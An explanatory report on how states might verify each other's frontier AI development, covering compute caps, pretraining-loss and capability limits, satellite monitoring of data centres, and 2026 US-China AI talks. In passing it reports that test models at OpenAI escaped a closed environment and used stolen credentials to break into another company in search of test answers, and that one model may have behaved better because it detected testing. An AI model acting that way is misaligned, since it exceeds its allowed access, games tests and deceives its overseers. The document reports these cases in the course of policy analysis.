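# Verifying another state's frontier AI development, and the limits of what outsiders can know

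## What it means to verify another state's AI development

Verifying a state's AI development means gathering and judging evidence on whether the state is keeping a stated commitment about the AI systems its government or companies build. The idea comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles, at first from satellites and later with inspectors on the ground, because neither would accept limits on the other's word alone. Some researchers and company heads now want something similar for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The usual example is the United States and China, and each would have to check the other and let itself be checked.

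### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict how a text continues. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The remaining prediction error is called the model's loss, and one family of proposals would set the legal limit in terms of loss. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The developer then runs the model for users, which is called inference.

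Engineers measure the size of a training run in *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For pretraining a rule of thumb gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. The product is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit for counting AI chips, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run, so 10,000 of them would need about three and a half months. With their servers and cooling they would draw something like 14 megawatts the whole time, as much as a small town. The largest companies have sites many times that size.

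Outsiders have the best chance of noticing pretraining. Its chips must exchange results every few seconds, which is a reason to put them close together, in buildings with substations and cooling plant. Reinforcement learning is less conspicuous. Much of its computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as answering users, and groups of chips in different places can share it. A data centre could serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, and it would look the same from outside. Data, algorithms and the finished model leave hardly any physical trace. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

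This is why most proposals start from the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the reasons in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Frontier training needs compute, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easier to spot than data or algorithms, and inspectors can count them. Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. The industry is also narrow, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. A verifier can use a chip count to work out how much training a state could do, but must still find out what the state did with the chips. Verifiers can't yet do this by looking inside the models, since the Board judges current techniques inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to another party.

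### Verification, monitoring and domestic oversight

Suppose China had promised to keep every training run below some amount of compute, and an American satellite photographed a new building in Inner Mongolia with a 200-megawatt substation. Taking the photograph is *monitoring*, which means collecting the data used to judge compliance. Verification also includes the judgement itself, in which analysts decide whether the building, together with everything else they know, means that China has broken its promise. If China had promised nothing, the photograph would still be useful intelligence, but there would be no commitment to verify.

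The Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more loosely, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". This covers a company that reassures its customers and a regulator that audits a company at home. Checking a foreign state is harder than either. A government can compel its own companies to hand over documents, and it can enter their offices and prosecute anyone who lies. It has none of these powers over companies abroad. The Board mentions that the EU, the United States and China already have oversight bodies that audit AI developers or require reports from them, and it adds that self-reporting is no substitute for external checks. Between rival states, even a domestic audit is not enough, because the auditor belongs to the state under suspicion. If Beijing had ordered a laboratory to train a forbidden model, Washington would have no reason to trust a Chinese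 regulator's certificate, and the same would apply if the roles were reversed.

Developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the Board points out, so some of a state's AI development may take place outside its territory.

### Three limits on an outsider

An outsider can fail to verify a commitment because the facts are hidden, which is the limit of *access*. Satellite images can show the roof of a data centre and the heat coming off it, but not the job its chips are running. The host may have legitimate reasons for refusing access. The Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic information such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Engineering helps more with access than with the other limits, and proposals range from tamper-proof meters on chips to inspections of whole laboratories.

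Outsiders can sometimes see the facts and still not know what they mean, which is the limit of *interpretation*. If a host keeps inspectors waiting at the gate for two days, it may be covering something up, or its ministry may require three signatures for every visit. Someone who knows how the ministry works could probably tell which. More data would not settle the question without such local knowledge.

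The limit of *standing* is the objection that the matter is not the outsider's to judge, even if the outsider has all the facts and reads them correctly. The Board expects some resistance on this ground from actors who see verification as overly intrusive governance of their domestic affairs. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known general argument that foreigners are in no position to judge another state's government. The host's consent might answer this objection, but better satellite imagery would not.

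A verifier will often meet these limits together. A state that refuses an inspection blocks access, and it will usually justify the refusal by appealing to sovereignty, which is a claim about standing. A state has good reason to argue this way whether it is hiding something or just doesn't want foreigners in its laboratories.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international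 effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. They are particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

Support for the statement varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) reprints a count from that evening, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. It shows that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Across the three companies, about one employee in twenty-five had signed, so the statement's weight comes more from who the signatories are than from their number.

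Competitors need verification because they do not trust one another to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would pull ahead, and that the laboratories therefore want a neutral party to confirm that everyone is slowing at once. States face the same problem. Many in the industry have long believed that an American pause would hand the lead to China, and some of the experts Nolan cites suggest a deal modeled on nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification.

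Amodei took up the theme in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gives two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident at OpenAI that came to light shortly before the July statement. Models under test broke out of a closed environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of the answers to the test.

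Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for making any of these commitments verifiable, and Anthropic has adopted that step on its own. Embedded evaluators could plausibly verify commitments within one country. They would not be enough on their own for the third step, because they work where a company has let them in, and Beijing has no particular reason to believe an American evaluator's report on an American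 company.

By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines American legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Coordination and export controls are compatible but in tension. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why China should open its data centres to a state that is trying to keep them short of chips, and would also notice that Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

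### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, during talks in the United States, the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the results. The AI provisions in its seventh item only set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, schedule the next exchange for November, and add a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

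The American version has the same content in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls the new body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the White House, both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is a small example of the interpretation limit. Donald Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", but a foreign analyst who did not know this could easily conclude that the American text covers only a future system smarter than any human.

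The two sides also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently. Beijing sees it as one channel among several. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who welcomed it as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and insisted that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a more practical American account. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails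 because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's own remark was broader and did not single out military use. He said the two countries should coordinate more, prevent risks from AI and keep it always under human control (Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026, in Russian). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

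These published terms do not let either state check what the other is training. They contain no limit on training, no duty to declare chips or sites, and no right of inspection. An exchange of testing methods would show Washington how Chinese laboratories test their models, but not which models they have. The incident channel depends on each state choosing to report its own incidents, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Silence could mean that nothing had gone wrong, or that something had and the government preferred to keep quiet. The military understanding is at least a commitment, but it concerns how commanders use AI, which counting chips would not reveal.

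The talks still have some value. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relations. A later agreement on training would need officials who know each other and a channel for notifications, and the September terms begin to provide both.

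The dispute over chips has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He and his colleagues expect Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

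## Choosing a commitment that can be checked

If Trump and Xi used the Miami summit to promise that their countries would slow AI development, neither government could catch the other breaking that promise, because nobody would know what had to slow down or by how much. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say the first step towards "pacing", the industry's word for deliberate slowing, is to agree on a standard. Developers would have to decide whether the standard concerns what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, or how companies split their resources between running current models and building new ones. Beijing dismissed the September calls for pacing as fearmongering, but Singer thinks it may change its mind if Chinese companies start to see catastrophic risks in their own models.

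*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how goals like this can become "concrete, checkable claims". One such claim might be that during 2027 no organisation in China or the United States, and none acting for them abroad, will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model. A single larger run would make the claim false, so to confirm it the verifier has to rule out such a run in every building that could host one. A promise that one named data centre will do nothing but answer users' queries during March is easier to confirm, but checking it would tell the verifier nothing about other buildings.

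For each possible commitment, negotiators need to know what the verifier would have to observe and whether a state could comply and still build the dangerous system.

### A cap on training compute

A verifier can convert a compute cap into a number of chips running for a given time. An H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵, which comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A cap of 10²⁶ operations is therefore equivalent to 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer could supply with 32,000 chips running for 90 days or 16,000 running for 180.

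The same arithmetic for lower caps, with 1.4 kilowatts per chip for servers and cooling, gives:

| Cap (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Time 10,000 hidden chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 45 MW | 289 days |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 3 days |
| 10²² | 290 | 3 | 5 kW | 42 minutes |

Under a cap of 10²⁶, the verifier is looking for an industrial site. Under a cap of 10²⁴, a cheat needs only forty servers with eight chips each, which would fit in one room of a large office building. The lower cap also requires a far more accurate count of chips. If a state owns a million H100-equivalents, a count that is 1 per cent too low misses 10,000 of them. Those chips would have to run undetected for more than nine months to break the higher cap, but only about three days to break the lower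 one.

There is still a good argument for a low cap, even though it makes small violations easier to hide. A verifier mainly wants to catch violations that matter, and a run slightly over 10²⁴ probably matters less than one slightly over 10²⁶. To reach the frontier under a low cap, a cheat would have to exceed the limit many times over. That would take many more chips and more time than a small violation, so it would be no easier to hide.

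The margin shrinks as algorithms improve, because developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had commonly assumed much more. A treaty with a 10²⁶ cap would therefore have permitted most of that year's progress at a leading laboratory. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosures, notes that California and New York use the same figure to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, and that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.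 He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Negotiators would also have to define a training run. A developer could stop just short of the cap, wait a few months and resume training the same model. It could also have a large model write training text for a small one, and count only the operations spent on the small one. The cap would be easy to evade unless it covered these routes, but the verifier would then have to trace all the earlier models and training runs that contributed to a model. No one can determine that history from a building's power supply.

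### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The most detailed draft of a compute treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

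These numbers are low on purpose. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues consider setting the threshold too high much worse than setting it too low. They note that some models near the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew worldwide attention that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by their estimate, which 1,300 chips could supply in 90 days. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a 10²⁴ FLOP training run yield a more capable model by the time any treaty takes effect.

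The limit of 16 chips makes sense for the prohibition. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴, and by then someone would probably have noticed, or the chips would be obsolete. But they would reach 10²², the level that requires approval, in 18 days. A small group could therefore carry out such a run without approval on chips that no inspector watches, and the coalition would have to rely on the law and on informants to find out. Twenty such groups could also link their chips over the internet. With 320 chips, they could break the prohibition in 90 days if the slow connections didn't hold them back too much.

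MIRI's middle band amounts to a reporting duty with a veto. States could also adopt a *duty to declare* large runs, with no cap at all. The verifier would compare the declared runs with evidence about chips and sites, and an undeclared large run would be a breach whatever the model could do. A state could still declare a reckless run and go ahead with it. But each side would learn what the other's normal activity looks like, and a government that rejects slowing down might still agree to declare. Neither side would give up much except information, although laboratories like to keep the size and timing of their runs secret.

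### Pretraining loss as a limit

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a treaty could limit something closer to capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one candidate on 22 November 2026. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a text is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

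A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term Pachocki prefers, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that across 13 models the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The latest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities somewhere between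 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range in two or three months. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross each one until they have reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI employees replied to critics such as Davidmanheim that this was not yet a specific proposal.

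Loss is an attractive measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike most tests, doesn't top out when models get good. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they get a warning before the stage that may add risk.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses, called loss an excellent research tool and argued against resting a limit on it. The main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

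| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies use different test data and units, so readers can compare losses only within a company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how far to rely on a limit on loss. Pachocki's graph supports Kaplan's conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely moved in the almost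 three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse while keeping the product just as useful, either by changing how training winds down or by training the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data and try to recover the hidden ability through further training.

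Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. The evidence is a set of automated audits in which larger models misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because all four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. In favour of a cap, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

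None of the three was writing about treaties, and a limit between states would be harder to operate than one between companies. OpenAI measured loss on private code, which it is unlikely to share with Beijing. Public text wouldn't work either, because models have probably trained on it and would predict it too well. Laboratories also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would bring it closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, and that seems right for the measurement itself. But the verifier can test only the models it is shown, and a state with a secret model would not submit it, so a loss limit can't work without a separate way to find undeclared training runs.

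Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as a first standard that developers could amend later. They worry more that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. A state that later abandoned the limit, or stole the methods, could catch up very quickly.

### Limits on capability

A capability limit would prohibit models that score above a certain level or can do certain things, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. It targets the danger more directly than any limit on inputs. Kaplan's set of measures would include a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

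The verifier has to run tests on the finished model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations and that evaluations were not on track to be good enough. The problem appears to have grown since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Governments would also have to agree on the scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, puts o3 at 147, two points below Anthropic's version, and a government accused of breaking a treaty would certainly bring up that difference.

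Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to game than loss, because a developer who makes a model look weak either ships a worse product or has to lie. This is persuasive for models on sale, but much less so for a model that a government keeps for its own use, since there are no customers to disappoint. Companies also keep strong models to themselves for months. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, while its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Chinese inspectors who tested only Anthropic's public products would have missed this gap of nearly seven points, and American inspectors could make the same mistake in Hangzhou.

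### Automated research and inference-only chips

A treaty might instead ban automated AI research, which particularly worries those who signed the July statement. The verifier would have to know what AI agents are doing inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some relevant quantities, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. Outsiders can't observe either of these. A ban would also need a definition that separates a forbidden AI researcher from the coding assistant that an engineer uses to fix a bug.

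Outside evaluators can have trouble assessing AI R&D acceleration even when the developer cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access. Much of the confidential evidence they saw could still plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less and find it harder to interpret.

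A limit on how companies use their chips might be a workable substitute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and have an independent auditor check the totals. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on such work and 19 per cent on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping this work at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They admit that they can't define the restricted category precisely, and a company could leave some chips unreported. A waiting period is simpler to define, and Amodei has suggested that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The auditor would still have to read internal logs, but would have a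 much clearer idea of what to look for.

Under an *inference-only* rule, chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring chips with this distinction because it would let people keep using today's AI. The verifier has to tell from the workload whether a chip is running a model or training one, which is harder with reinforcement learning because most of the work in that kind of training is generating answers. A worse problem is that a state could obey the rule completely while its chips ran thousands of copies of an existing model to design the next one, as long as it postponed the training. This is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restriction.

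### Distinguishability and integration

Inference-only chips pose a problem that political scientists have studied in older technologies. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that arms control depends on two features of the mix. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, the verifier needs more intrusive monitoring to detect a violation. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. When it is high, intrusive monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. States can often accept one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology has both, because neither side can tolerate the monitoring needed to detect cheating.

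AI compute comes close to that bad combination. The same chip can serve a bank or an army, and the verifier of a training treaty also has to separate permitted from forbidden workloads. Integration is also high, because large data centres hold customers' data, valuable model weights and perhaps military work. An inspector who sees enough to rule out a forbidden run may therefore see a great deal else.

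The trade-off between detection and secrecy depends partly on what the parties choose to promise. If both states kept large training runs in dedicated sites, separate from commercial and military work, inspectors could examine the runs more closely while exposing fewer secrets. The trade-off also depends on the method of verification. Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. For a compute cap, oversight might mean an auditor who reads a laboratory's logs. Proof might mean a mathematical demonstration that a run stayed under the cap, with the model itself kept secret, and infrastructure might mean meters built into the chips or the data centre. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so negotiators can't yet assume that proofs or meters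 will let them avoid choosing between detection and secrecy.

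## What can be learned from outside without permission

A state that has no inspectors or meters inside another's data centres can still watch them from outside. Arms controllers call the tools for this *national technical means*. People usually associate the term with satellites and signals intelligence, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends it to anything a state can use without the other's approval, including energy data, customs records, bank reports and informants. Most of these tools are better at finding data centres than at showing what their chips are computing.

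### From chips to megawatts

A large training run uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s draws 45 megawatts, as much as about 37,000 American homes. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ operations on 320 H100s draws 0.45 megawatts, about as much as a large office building.

Both figures are small compared with the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 147 megawatts for a single building at Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Texas, so the larger run would use less than a third of one building's power. A verifier would probably notice a new 45-megawatt load at an isolated site, but could easily overlook it inside a campus that the treaty allows.

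If the verifier doesn't know how long a run lasted, energy is a better guide than power. On H100s, 10²⁶ operations take about 97 gigawatt-hours, however many chips share the work. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could estimate how many operations a data centre had performed from a reasonably accurate reading of the energy it received. That estimate could only set an upper limit on the operations used for training, because answering users takes energy too. It would also depend on the type of chip, since newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour.

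Wasil and colleagues expect coarse readings of electricity use to catch only large violations. A run of 10²⁴ operations could escape detection because it needs only about one gigawatt-hour, which a 100-megawatt site uses in ten hours. The readings are also hard to get. A foreign government would usually have to steal the grid data, and the host could keep the load off the public grid by putting its data centre inside a power plant.

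### Watching a site from orbit

Epoch AI has run the most thorough public trial of satellite monitoring, using commercial images to build an open database of AI data centres. Its staff usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then search the images for cooling units with large fans, a row of backup diesel generators and a substation. An American substation is usually an open yard of cables and boxes, while a Chinese one is often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

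The analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans, which gives them

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. From the power, the analysts work out the number of chips:

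chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

The two overheads cover everything else in and around the servers. This step requires knowing the type of chip, which satellites can't see through a roof, so Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner has been buying. A wrong guess can throw the estimate far off. Forty-two megawatts would run roughly 30,000 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a 42-megawatt building in Inner Mongolia at only 19,000 H100-equivalents, because it contains Huawei's Ascend chips, which do less work for the same power.

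That building is part of a Huawei campus in Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the signs that analysts used to follow its growth:

| Date | Signs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing, after an official ceremony | Construction has begun |
| June 2025 | Coloured traces on the fans of Building 1 | Building 1 is running, at 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane and no vapour at Building 4 | Building 4 is not yet at full capacity |
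| May 2026 | Coloured traces and parked cars at Building 4 | The campus has reached 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Coloured traces at Building 5 | The campus has reached 170 MW |

The coloured traces appear because a satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade is in a new place each time.

Building 1 started running 20 months after the land was cleared. Even the largest sites now take less than two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival who sees the land being cleared may get more than a year's warning of a new campus. The rival gets no such warning of a training run, because the cooling fans run the same way when the chips are serving customers. By August, Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 36 days if they ran as efficiently as H100s do in a large training run.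 A state that installed chips in an existing factory would also give less warning, since it would have no land to clear or roof to build.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Horinger's 170 megawatts, that means a range of about 120 to 240. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But the analysts tuned the model partly on the same data, so it may do worse on sites outside that data.

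Some mistakes have been much bigger. The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

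Finding the sites has proved harder than measuring them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began with 13 of the largest American sites. The database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by November 2025 and 46 per cent by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79. Most of the rest may not be secret, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and warns that it misses many sites under 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. A major power's intelligence agencies have better satellites and far more analysts, so they can presumably cover more than 46 per cent, but how much more is not public.

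Infrared images might help identify data centres that look like other buildings. Wasil and colleagues think the heat from chips is difficult to mask, although a host could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell when a site has started operating, but a foreign government could hardly fly drones over Hohhot without permission. Heat alone also doesn't identify a data centre, because many factories give off 45 megawatts of heat.

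China would find more documents about American sites than the United States would find about Chinese ones. American companies need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often put the applications online, with the number and size of the generators and sometimes the blueprints. Permit records are less complete abroad, though the analysts studying Horinger found a local government notice that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing. Chinese sites may also be smaller and so harder to spot. The whole Horinger site drew less power in August than two of Abilene's buildings, and if that is typical, more of China's capacity is near the size that trackers miss. But China would often struggle to tell which American company was using a known building, because AI companies rent much of their compute under secret contracts.

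### Purchases, money and informants

If a region imports far more advanced chips than its known data centres need, it may have an unknown one. Customs records could show this excess months before that data centre starts running. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines customs data with domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips are. But customs records don't include chips that a country makes for itself, like the ones at Horinger, and a state could also cheat by using older chips that it imported before anyone was counting.

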